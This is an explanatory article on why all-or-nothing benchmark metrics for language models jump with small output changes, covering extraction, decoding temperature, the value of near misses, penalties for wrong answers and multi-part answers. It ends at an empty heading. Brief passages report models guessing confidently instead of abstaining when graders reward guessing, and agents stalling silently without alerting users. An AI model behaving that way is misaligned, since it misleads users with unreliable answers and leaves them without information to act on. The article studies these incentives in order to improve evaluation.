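# Non-smooth utility functions in NLP metrics: why small changes in outputs can flip benchmark scores

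## How a model's output becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a procedure for scoring a model's outputs. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and developers use them to track a single model during training. The reference answer is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and the scorer is the program, model or person that turns an output into a score.

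Many benchmarks score each item as either 1 or 0. An answer that differs from the reference answer by one digit then scores 0, the same as a blank answer. Such scoring is non-smooth, meaning that a small change in an output, or in the probabilities the model generates it from, can produce a jump in the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to accuracy and exact match, two of the measures defined below.

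The related phrase "non-smooth utility" draws on economics. A utility function measures how much an output, or a model, is worth to someone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, give the example of a consumer who assigns 10 units to two apples and 8 to one orange. The numbers show which option the consumer prefers and by how much.

### From probabilities to text

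One question in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is "What is the remainder when 7²⁰²² is divided by 1,000?" Every answer in this high-school contest is a whole number from 0 to 999. The reference answer here is 49, because 7²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, so 7²⁰²² leaves the same remainder as 7².

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The log-likelihood of the text is the logarithm of that product. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.4 and a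 log-likelihood of about −0.92 (in natural logarithms). A slight change in either token's probability changes the log-likelihood only slightly.

Suppose the model has worked correctly up to its last line, where it gives a probability of 0.48 to the token 49, 0.46 to the token 43, and spreads the remaining 0.06 over other numbers. The decoder, the software that picks tokens from these probabilities, has to write one of them, and it writes 49. Unless someone has stored the probabilities, a reader can't tell that 43 was almost as likely, because a model that gave 49 a probability of 0.99 would have produced the same line.

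The decoder also has a length limit, and output that reaches it may stop before any answer appears. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on the 1,319 test items of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, changing only the length limit. Accuracy was 0.08% at 8 tokens, 51.55% at 256 and 93.18% at 1,024.

### From text to a 0 or a 1

The output in the example is a page of working that ends with 049 in a box. Prompts for mathematics benchmarks often request this LaTeX formatting because a program can search for it. In the extraction step, the scorer picks the final answer out of the output. The scorer in *Pause and Reflect* (2026) takes the last box in the text. If there is no box, it looks for a phrase such as "The answer is" or a number at the end.

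Extraction discards the working behind an answer. A sound derivation and a lucky guess both become the string 049, and Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) warn in *MathArena* that models can reach correct final answers through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration. A derivation that fails only in its last subtraction also becomes just a wrong number.

The choice of extraction rule can change a score more than the choice of model. Verma scored one fixed set of GSM8K outputs with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each output gave an accuracy of 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. Benchmarks also differ in how they treat outputs that yield no answer. The protocol in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts them as wrong, whereas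 *Rank4Gen* (2026) describes one that queries the model again, for up to three attempts.

The scorer then normalises the extracted string, rewriting it in a standard form. The procedure in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) strips commas, surrounding spaces, units and formatting. For AIME items, *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* ignores leading zeros, so 049 becomes 49. For answers in words, scorers commonly also convert capitals to lower case and drop articles and punctuation. Normalisation deliberately discards information, which mostly helps because it removes score jumps unrelated to mathematics. But it can go too far, since stripping units makes 49 metres and 49 kilometres the same answer.

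The scorer then compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest comparison is exact match:

exact match = 1 if norm(extracted answer) = norm(reference answer), otherwise 0

Here norm stands for normalisation. Against a reference answer of 49, the string 049 scores 1 and the string 48 scores 0.

Mathematics scorers often test for equivalence as well, so that 1/2 and 0.5 agree. Balunovic and colleagues convert LaTeX answers into algebraic expressions and compare them with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program. They also run a judge model (a language model used as a scorer) and inspect by hand the answers on which the two methods disagree. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of the same evaluation platform, reports such disagreements on fewer than 1% of answers. These checks make the score more reliable, but it is still either 1 or 0. Wrong answers score 0 however close they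 are to the correct one, so 48, 7 and an empty box all get the same score.

Multiple-choice items can skip text generation altogether. The scorer reads off the probability that the model gives to each option:

multiple-choice accuracy = 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0

A multiple-choice item scores 1 if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.34 and the next most likely option 0.33, but 0 if those two probabilities are swapped. Some benchmarks instead have the model write an option letter, which they extract and score by exact match on that one character.

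For programming items the scorer runs the model's program on a set of tests:

item score = 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0

pass rate = sum of item scores ÷ number of items

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) records a program that passed 99.1% of its test cases but received the verdict "Wrong Answer". The next revision passed them all and was judged "Accepted". The pass rate is therefore the share of items solved and does not reflect the share of tests passed within an item.

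### From item scores to a rank

The answer 49 has earned its 1, which now joins the scores of the other items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, describe evaluation as three operations: selecting items, scoring them and aggregating the scores. Ordinary accuracy is the case in which the benchmark uses all its items, scores each one 0 or 1 and takes the mean:

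accuracy = (score on item 1 + … + score on item N) ÷ N

The mean does not show which items a model solved. Two models that each solve 15 of 30 problems have the same accuracy even if they solve none of the same problems, and a hard problem counts the same as an easy one.

A leaderboard then ranks models by their mean scores, which discards the size of the gaps between them. Balunovic and colleagues gave each model four attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2025, so each mean rests on 120 answers. GPT-5 scored 95.0% and GLM 4.5 scored 93.3%, or 114 correct answers against 112. A ranking on that contest places them first and second, and a gap of fifty answers would produce the same order.

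### Three meanings of non-smooth

If the correct answer is 49 and a model's output changes from 49 to 48, the item's score drops from 1 to 0, with no partial credit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form. Suppose a hidden score z rises smoothly with model size s, say z = a·log s + b, and the benchmark score is 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score then jumps from 0 to 1 at τ even though z changes smoothly.

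The expected score behaves differently. It is the average score that a model would get on an item over many sampled answers:

expected score = sum over all possible outputs of (probability of the output × its score)

When each answer scores either 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability of a correct answer. It is continuous in the model's probabilities, so a small enough change in them produces a small change in the expected score, but it can still be very steep. This happens when an answer needs many tokens and all must be right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) approximates the probability of such an answer as the per-token probability raised to the power of the number of tokens. For twenty tokens, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 per token raises the expected score from 12% to 36%, which looks like a jump on a coarse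 chart.

Schaeffer and colleagues call exact string match "nonlinear" and multiple-choice accuracy "discontinuous", even though exact match can drop from 1 to 0 over one digit. The labels make sense as descriptions of how each metric responds to changes in the model's probabilities. Exact match is discontinuous in the text of one output, but its expected value over sampled outputs is continuous in the probabilities. Multiple-choice accuracy is discontinuous in the probabilities themselves, because it depends only on which option has the largest one.

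A model's rank can also stay the same while its accuracy changes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe this as non-smooth utility, because a gain in accuracy has value on a leaderboard only if it changes the order of the models. In a table of seven models in *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 is third on final-answer mathematics with 82.3%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 85.8%. A gain of three points would leave GPT-5.4 in third place, while a gain of four would move it to second.

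Benchmark maintainers need to know which of these applies, because the remedies differ. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the expected score, but that score remains just as sensitive to small changes in the model. Publishing accuracies next to ranks shows how far apart the models are, but doesn't change the score of an answer that missed by one digit.

### Sampling and the most probable token

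The decoder determines whether a benchmark measures an expected score. A sampling decoder draws each token at random according to its probability. One sampled answer still scores 0 or 1, but the average over repeated samples approaches the expected score, 0.48 in the example. If further training lowers the probability of 49 to 0.46 and raises that of 43 to 0.48, the expected score falls by two points.

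Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the small shift in probability changes the model's answer on every run from 49, which scores 1, to 43, which scores 0. An item whose score changes between right and wrong is called a flip. In a longer text, the effect can begin far from the answer, because a different token early on alters the context for everything after it.

A setting called temperature connects the two methods. At temperature T the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Low temperatures favour the leading token, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero. Applied to the last line of the worked example, the rule gives these expected scores:

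| Temperature | 49 has 0.48, 43 has 0.46 | 49 has 0.46, 43 has 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |

Averaging over a benchmark partly smooths out the jumps, because different items flip at different points. With 1,000 items, each flip moves the mean by a tenth of a percentage point, so the curve may look smooth even though each item's score changes in a single step.

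Two reasonable arguments support greedy scoring. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable. A training method that merely sharpens a model's probabilities can therefore raise its sampled score but not its greedy one. The paper also argues that a practitioner who wants one attempt per problem would decode greedily anyway. The second argument is weaker for hosted chat models. Aboulalaâ reports that sampling is the norm in conversational systems as of 2026, and that several frontier models reject any change to the sampling settings.

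The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy varies considerably by model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems averaged 64.6% over five training checkpoints under greedy decoding and 61.5% under sampling, and it trended upward across training under both. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that the two averages were within 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math but 12 to 18 points apart for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which repeated itself endlessly under greedy decoding. The DeepSeek model's scores also varied more between training runs with different random seeds, with a spread of 2.7 to 9.6 points under greedy decoding compared with at most 1.0 point under sampling.

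Lowering the temperature is a poor way to steady a score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that it changes the mean as well as the noise, whereas averaging over several samples per item does not change the mean. Averaging requires more computation, however. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that runs of the same model differed by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer samples per item; with 64, its scores came within about 1 point of the published ones.

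## Deciding what a near miss is worth

A near miss is an output that is almost right but gets no credit under all-or-nothing scoring, such as 48 when the correct answer is 49. Averaging over more samples steadies the score, but it doesn't determine whether a near miss deserves any credit. That depends on how someone will use the answer. Being off by one hardly matters when estimating the size of a crowd, but someone who dials extension 48 instead of 49 reaches the wrong desk. A score of 0 is one possible judgement of a near miss's value.

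### Leaderboards and practitioners as consumers

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider the value of whole models. They treat both the leaderboard and the practitioner (anyone who uses models) as consumers of models, and compare their utility functions. They concede that calling an inanimate leaderboard a consumer is unorthodox. They do so because people use leaderboards as a stand-in for what practitioners prefer, and giving each a utility function shows where the two diverge.

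Only rank counts for a leaderboard, so its utility is a step function of accuracy, with a jump wherever a model overtakes a competitor. A practitioner's utility depends on accuracy and other properties, such as size, speed and energy use. One person may prefer the large version of the language model BERT, with 95% accuracy on some task, while another may prefer the smaller version, with 90%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that any gain in accuracy is worth at least a little to a practitioner if everything else is held constant.

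They describe a task on which a simple model of short word sequences scores 78%, an older type of neural network scores 81%, and the leader, built on BERT, scores 92%. Some practitioners would be content with a light, cheap model at about 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers no incentive to build one. A model at 85% would take second place on this short list, as would one at 82% or 91%, and its low running cost would not affect its rank. On the longer leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most submissions were large models with more than 85% accuracy, so a light model at that level would rank near the bottom.

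Their main remedy is for leaderboards to require developers to report model size, energy efficiency, training time and latency (the delay before an answer arrives), and ideally accuracy on the group of people the model serves worst. Practitioners could then re-rank the models using their own weights, or filter out those that are too large. For a group with shared needs, maintainers could estimate a common utility function by asking, for example, how much people would pay to cut latency from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer it from the models people use. These remedies would help a reader find the cheap model at 85%, but they don't change how individual items are scored.

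The premise that practitioners' utility is smooth needs more support than the paper gives it. The paper's basic assumption, that utility never falls as accuracy rises, is as true of a step function as of a smooth one. The paper also mentions developers with few resources who might build a minimal system that meets "some desired threshold". A practitioner with such a requirement has a step function too. If a firm will automate its invoice sorting only at 95% accuracy, an improvement from 85% to 94% gains it nothing.

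A smooth utility function is more plausible for practitioners as a group than for a single firm. Suppose a thousand firms have minimum accuracy requirements spread evenly between 80% and 90%. Each extra point of accuracy in that range makes the model usable for another hundred firms, so the total benefit rises steadily even though each firm's benefit arrives in one jump. A public benchmark serves the whole group, so its maintainers have good reason to publish accuracies alongside ranks. A firm choosing a model for itself should first work out its own threshold.

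### When only the correct answer will do

There is a strong case for giving a single wrong answer no credit, even when it is close. Jason Wei makes it in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replying to the claim that sudden gains in ability across model sizes depend on the choice of metric. He says that someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. He grants that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but argues that partial credit for 37 wouldn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. Researchers also optimise for whatever benchmarks measure, so Wei wants benchmarks to measure the behaviour people care about.

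If the reference answer is 40,000, then 39,999 is off by only 1 but matches none of its digits, while 90,000 is off by 50,000 but matches four of the five. A rule based on numerical distance and a rule based on matching digits would rank these two answers in opposite orders. There is no arithmetical reason to prefer either rule, which is why the choice can seem arbitrary.

Wei thinks a "surrogate" measure that improves steadily would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict a later rise in exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence of such a measure. A developer can therefore treat near misses as a possible sign of progress and still agree that they are worthless to the person who asked for the sum.

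Wei's argument is also compatible with smooth utility for the model as a whole. If every correct sum is worth the same to a user and every wrong one is worth nothing, the user's total benefit rises in proportion to accuracy, even though each sum is all-or-nothing.

Passwords are the clearest case for a step function, because a password with fifteen of its sixteen characters correct does not grant access. Similarly, a program with one missing bracket may not run. In both cases, software accepts or rejects the whole output, and nobody repairs it. But if a programmer reads the code first, they can add the bracket in seconds, so the near miss is worth almost as much as a correct program. The value of an output can therefore depend on whether a person can correct it before it is used.

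A near miss in translation still has value, because one clumsy word on a page leaves the rest usable. Exact match against a single reference translation would also give 0 to most good translations, since there are many ways to phrase a page. A summary with twenty claims, one of them false, still gives the reader nineteen true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines any response with at least one falsehood as an error, which suits its proofs, but adds that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for open-ended requests, such as writing a biography.

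However, the number of mistakes is only a rough guide to the harm they do. A translator who drops the word "not" from a dosage instruction has made one small error with large consequences. The direction of an error can matter too. The 2026 successor to that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the example that overestimating a lift's capacity on its sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student to study.

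A scorer with intermediate grades can record some of these differences, but converting the grades to pass or fail can discard them. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) considers judge models that grade outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. If 0 and 0.5 both become "fail", an output can improve from 0 to 0.5 without changing its verdict, and two runs with different grades can look identical.

### Two models and a hundred five-digit answers

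Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each with a five-digit number as its reference answer. Model A gets 50 answers fully right and every digit wrong in the other 50. Model B gets 44 answers fully right and exactly one digit wrong in each of the other 56.

exact match: A = 50 ÷ 100 = 50%; B = 44 ÷ 100 = 44%

digits correct: A = (50 × 5) ÷ 500 = 50%; B = (44 × 5 + 56 × 4) ÷ 500 = 88.8%

A leads by 6 points on exact match, and B leads by 38.8 points on digits correct. Both calculations are sound, and more items of the same kind wouldn't bring them closer together. They differ in the value they give to an answer with one wrong digit. Call that value v, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and an answer with no correct digit is worth 0:

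total value of A = 50

total value of B = 44 + 56v

B is the better model when v exceeds 6 ÷ 56, or about 0.11. Exact match sets v to 0, and digits correct sets it to 0.8.

| Value of an answer with one wrong digit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50 | 16 |
| 0 (exact match) | 50 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 49.6 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 55.2 |
| 0.8 (digits correct) | 50 | 88.8 |

If the numbers are door codes, v is 0 and A is better. If a clerk checks every number against a paper original, correcting one digit may be much quicker than typing five, so v could easily be above 0.11. A negative v makes sense when a near miss does harm that an obvious error would not. For instance, a bookkeeper may notice a nonsensical total but overlook a wrong one that looks right.

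Neither measure suits a user who wants an estimate. If the correct answer is 52,318, then 52,319 is nearly perfect and 92,318 is useless, but both have four correct digits. This user needs a measure of numerical distance.

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing a utility function, and a maintainer who keeps exact match because it is the default has still set v, the value of a near miss, to 0. That may well be the right value, but publishing the number of near misses next to the score would let readers who disagree recalculate it with their own v.

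### What "I don't know" should score

All-or-nothing scoring also gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has probability p of being correct, guessing scores p points on average, which beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that marks only right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average.

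Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, while a reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K also give no credit for abstaining.

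This scoring can put the less reliable of two models on top. OpenAI gives these results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Accuracy is two points higher for o4-mini than for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini was wrong almost three times as often. If each correct answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts L points, the totals per 100 questions are 24 − 75L for o4-mini and 22 − 26L for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These are equal when L is 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

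A model may also lead in accuracy only because it is more willing to guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, o4-mini scored 20.6% on SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini 16.0% when the questions included no information about scoring, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of them. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%, so the order reversed.

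### How a penalty changes when guessing pays

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering has a positive expected score when the probability p of being correct is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), a threshold usually written t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for 75% in their 2025 paper, but their own formula, L = t ÷ (1 − t), gives 3.) A scorer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error.

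Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into each question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes, as students do in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. They want this done in mainstream benchmarks because a few separate tests of hallucination (plausible but false output) would have little influence while many benchmarks reward guessing.

The penalty affects which improvements look worthwhile to a developer. The 2026 successor paper tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary prompts, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when the same answers were scored with a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the mean score from 0.05 to 0.28.

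A small penalty may change very little. A traditional rule for multiple-choice exams deducts 1 ÷ (n − 1) points for a wrong answer, where n is the number of options, so that blind guessing earns zero on average. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point and the confidence threshold for answering is 25%, so any partial knowledge still makes a guess worthwhile. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this rule to 31 models on three benchmarks and found that they ranked in nearly the same order as by accuracy. This is largely because a model that never abstains and has accuracy a scores (na − 1) ÷ (n − 1), which rises linearly with a. If every item has the same number of options, only abstentions can change the order, and the models rarely abstained on the two easier benchmarks.

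One scoring scheme in the same study let a model keep trying until it found the correct option and gave more points for fewer attempts. This scheme often agreed best with user votes on LLM Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. That is some evidence that users value a model's ability to recover from a wrong first answer, which an accuracy score doesn't reward.

Heavier penalties for wrong answers do change how models rank. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions, scored on an index from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a correct one, and declining to answer is not penalized. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that publishes the benchmark, reported that xAI's Grok 4 ranked first on plain accuracy, while Anthropic led the index because its models gave fewer wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13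 points, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The index sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, which is too strict for a brainstorming tool and far too lenient for a dosage checker.

A penalty for errors also increases the loss from a near miss. With L = 3, writing 48 instead of 49 lowers the score by four points rather than one. In the five-digit example, a penalty of 1 takes model A from 50 to 0 and model B from 44 to −12. To discourage guessing and still recognise close answers, a benchmark needs a separate value for each kind of output. The penalty also increases the effect of scorer errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match failure can be a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted ones, and with L = 3 the model loses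 four points for it.

Wei Xing objects to the whole approach in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. The essay argues that the business incentives of consumer AI work against admitting uncertainty, because users want confident answers to any question. If a product's users really lose nothing from a wrong answer, plain accuracy describes their utility well. But a preference for confident replies is weak evidence that errors are harmless, because people often can't tell which confident replies are wrong.

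### Whether models follow the stated rule

A stated penalty works only if models respond to it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

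Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found similar behaviour on harder questions, even though the models' stated confidence contained usable information. When the researchers themselves dropped every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold, the scores improved. GPT-5-nano's average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, rose from −0.688 to −0.004 after adjusting for the size of the penalty.

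The four leading models in the 2026 successor paper abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose. But without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them.

More frequent abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at a stated threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, although a model following the rule would abstain at least as often at the higher threshold. A maintainer who adopts a stated penalty should therefore run the benchmark at several thresholds and check which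 items the model declines at each.

Training a model with penalties for errors works better than telling it about them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for errors. A deduction of 1 point cut the error rate from 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With a deduction of 20 points, it learned to abstain on every puzzle.

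They then scored each trained model under each penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a 10-point deduction averaged 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. No single model was best at every penalty, so a ranking of these models means little without a stated penalty for errors.

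Maintainers also have to decide which behaviour counts as abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests tool-using AI agents on a set of tasks that includes some where they should hold back. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but gave no sign that anything was wrong. *AgentAbstain* scores this as a failure, on the grounds that a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on. Giving these runs half credit left the ranking of 17 models almost unchanged, at a correlation of 0.958 with the original order. Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809 and raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 points.

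## Finding the thresholds and calculating their effect

A change in a model affects its benchmark score only when it pushes items across a threshold, so the effect depends on where the thresholds are and how many items are close to them. A maintainer can often estimate both from data that a benchmark run already produces, such as option probabilities or the number of correct fields in each answer.

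### Choosing the top option

Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice item probabilities of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, and the correct option is one of the two at 25%. The item scores 0. If further training raises the correct option to 27%, ahead of the other three, the item scores 1. A later rise from 27% to 90% leaves the score at 1, although the model has become much more confident in the correct answer.

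| Probability of the correct option | Change in top-option score | Change in expected score if the model samples an option | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 27% | +1 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| 27% to 90% | 0 | +0.63 | +1.20 |

The top-option score depends on the margin, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. The item's score flips when the margin crosses zero. With four options, the model always picks the correct one if its probability is above 50% and never does if it is below 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided. A correct option at 40% is picked if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%.

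Accuracy can fall while the model becomes more confident in the correct answers. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 40% and that of one wrong option rises from 24% to 45%, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

Stored option probabilities make the effect easy to estimate for a whole benchmark. If 1,000 items have margins spread evenly from −50 to +50 percentage points, raising every margin by 2 points flips about 20 items and adds 2 points to accuracy. If instead 300 of the items have margins spread evenly between −2 and +2 points, and the rest are far from zero, the same increase flips about 150 items and adds 15 points to accuracy.

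### Requiring every part to be right

The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use for a string of tokens applies to any answer in which every part must be right, such as a form with several fields. Suppose an answer has L parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and the parts are independent, meaning that success on one does not alter the chance of success on another. The probability of getting two parts right is p × p, the probability of getting three right is p × p × p, and for the whole answer:

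expected score = p^L

For L = 5, raising p from 0.80 to 0.98 raises the expected score from 33% to 90%. If each part were scored separately, the score would rise from 80% to 98%, less than a third as much.

Solving the formula for p shows where the rise happens:

| Number of parts | p for a 10% score | p for a 50% score | p for a 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 63.1% | 87.1% | 97.9% |
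| 20 | 89.1% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

With 100 parts, nearly all the visible progress happens in the last two or three percentage points of p. Models that get 90% and 95% of the parts right both score below 1%.

Multiplying p by 1.01 multiplies the expected score by 1.01^L. For L = 20, that factor is 1.22, so a 1% relative improvement per part raises the score by about 22%. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting value of p. From p = 0.95, the score rises by 7.9 points, from 35.8% to 43.7%. From p = 0.70, it rises by only about 0.02 points, from 0.08% to 0.10%.

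Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

log(expected score) = L × log(p)

For L = 20, values of p of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 give scores of 0.08%, 1.2% and 12%. On a linear axis, these scores look nearly flat and then rise sharply. Their natural logarithms are −7.1, −4.5 and −2.1, which rise fairly steadily. The apparent jump depends partly on the choice of axis, and a logarithmic axis can show early progress.

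Changing the axis doesn't change how many answers are fully right, though. A user gets one fully right answer in about 1,250 at p = 0.70 and one in about eight at p = 0.90, which is a large practical difference. A logarithmic axis also can't show a score of zero, and on 1,000 items at p = 0.70 there is a 45% chance that no answer is fully right.

The parts rarely have equal success rates, so the expected score is the product of the separate rates, and one weak part can lower it a lot. If 19 parts each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the expected score is 41%. Raising the weak part to 60% lifts the score to 50%, about as much as making all the other parts perfect.

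### Correlated errors and self-correction

The formula has a version that doesn't assume independence:

expected score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Here p₂ is the probability that part 2 is right given that part 1 was right, p₃ is the probability that part 3 is right given that parts 1 and 2 were right, and so on. The product depends only on the model's behaviour up to its first mistake. If the model doesn't go back and repair that mistake, the score is already 0 and further mistakes cannot lower it.

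When an answer counts only if every part is right, clustering errors in fewer answers raises the expected score, provided the average accuracy per part stays the same. For example, with 20 parts per answer and 95% accuracy per part, a model whose errors are independent scores 36%. The score is 95% if the model gets every part wrong in 5% of its answers and makes no errors in the rest, and 0 if it makes exactly one error in every answer.

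*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) shows how far subtasks in real tasks depart from independence. The study ran ten open-weight models on 396 agent tasks, each divided into three to six subtasks. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, the models earned an average of 59% of the weighted credit for subtasks and fully solved 53% of tasks. If each subtask had independently had a 59% chance of success, the models would have fully solved 21% of tasks with three subtasks and 4% of tasks with six. Runs that go wrong may fail several subtasks together, and some tasks are easy throughout while others are hard throughout. Because of both effects, raising the average subtask success rate to the power of the number of subtasks underestimates how often models fully solve tasks.

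Self-correction raises the score as well. If a model repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they count, the effective accuracy per part becomes:

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If p = 0.95 and the model repairs half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per part is 97.5%. For 20 parts, that raises the expected score from 36% to 60%. The same model can therefore score much higher on a benchmark that lets it check its work before submitting than on one that doesn't.

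### Comparing one field with two

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) tests the all-parts rule on nine trained language models, small to mid-range in size. It gives them 23 mathematical items and scores each answer twice, by exact match and by the share of correct fields. Five items ask for a single judgement. Six ask for two numbers, the smallest whole-number scale at which a formula reaches a threshold and the size of the increase there. The other 12 ask whether a set of examples determines the answer to a further question, and most of them require two fields.

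On the one-field items, the two scores agreed for every model, as they must, because a one-field answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong. On the 12 items with mostly two fields, exact match was close to the square of the graded score, as p^L predicts for L = 2. The choice of score also changed the order of some models. Qwen2.5 7B got 10 of the 23 items fully right and Llama 4 Scout got 9, but Llama 4 Scout led by 12.5 to 11.5 when each correct field earned credit.

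Eight models got none of the six threshold items fully right, and Qwen3 14B got all six. The graded score jumps too, since the other eight models scored at most 1.0 out of 6 on it. This contradicts Alpay and Alakkad, who attribute the jump to the two-field rule and describe the graded score as rising gradually. Squaring can make a gap look wider, but Qwen3 14B was much better at these items even without it.

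The paper calls the experiment "deliberately small", and its one-field and two-field items cover different subjects, so the subject varies along with the number of fields. A cleaner test would ask for one, two, four and eight fields from each item in the same set.

### Applying a cut-off to a graded score

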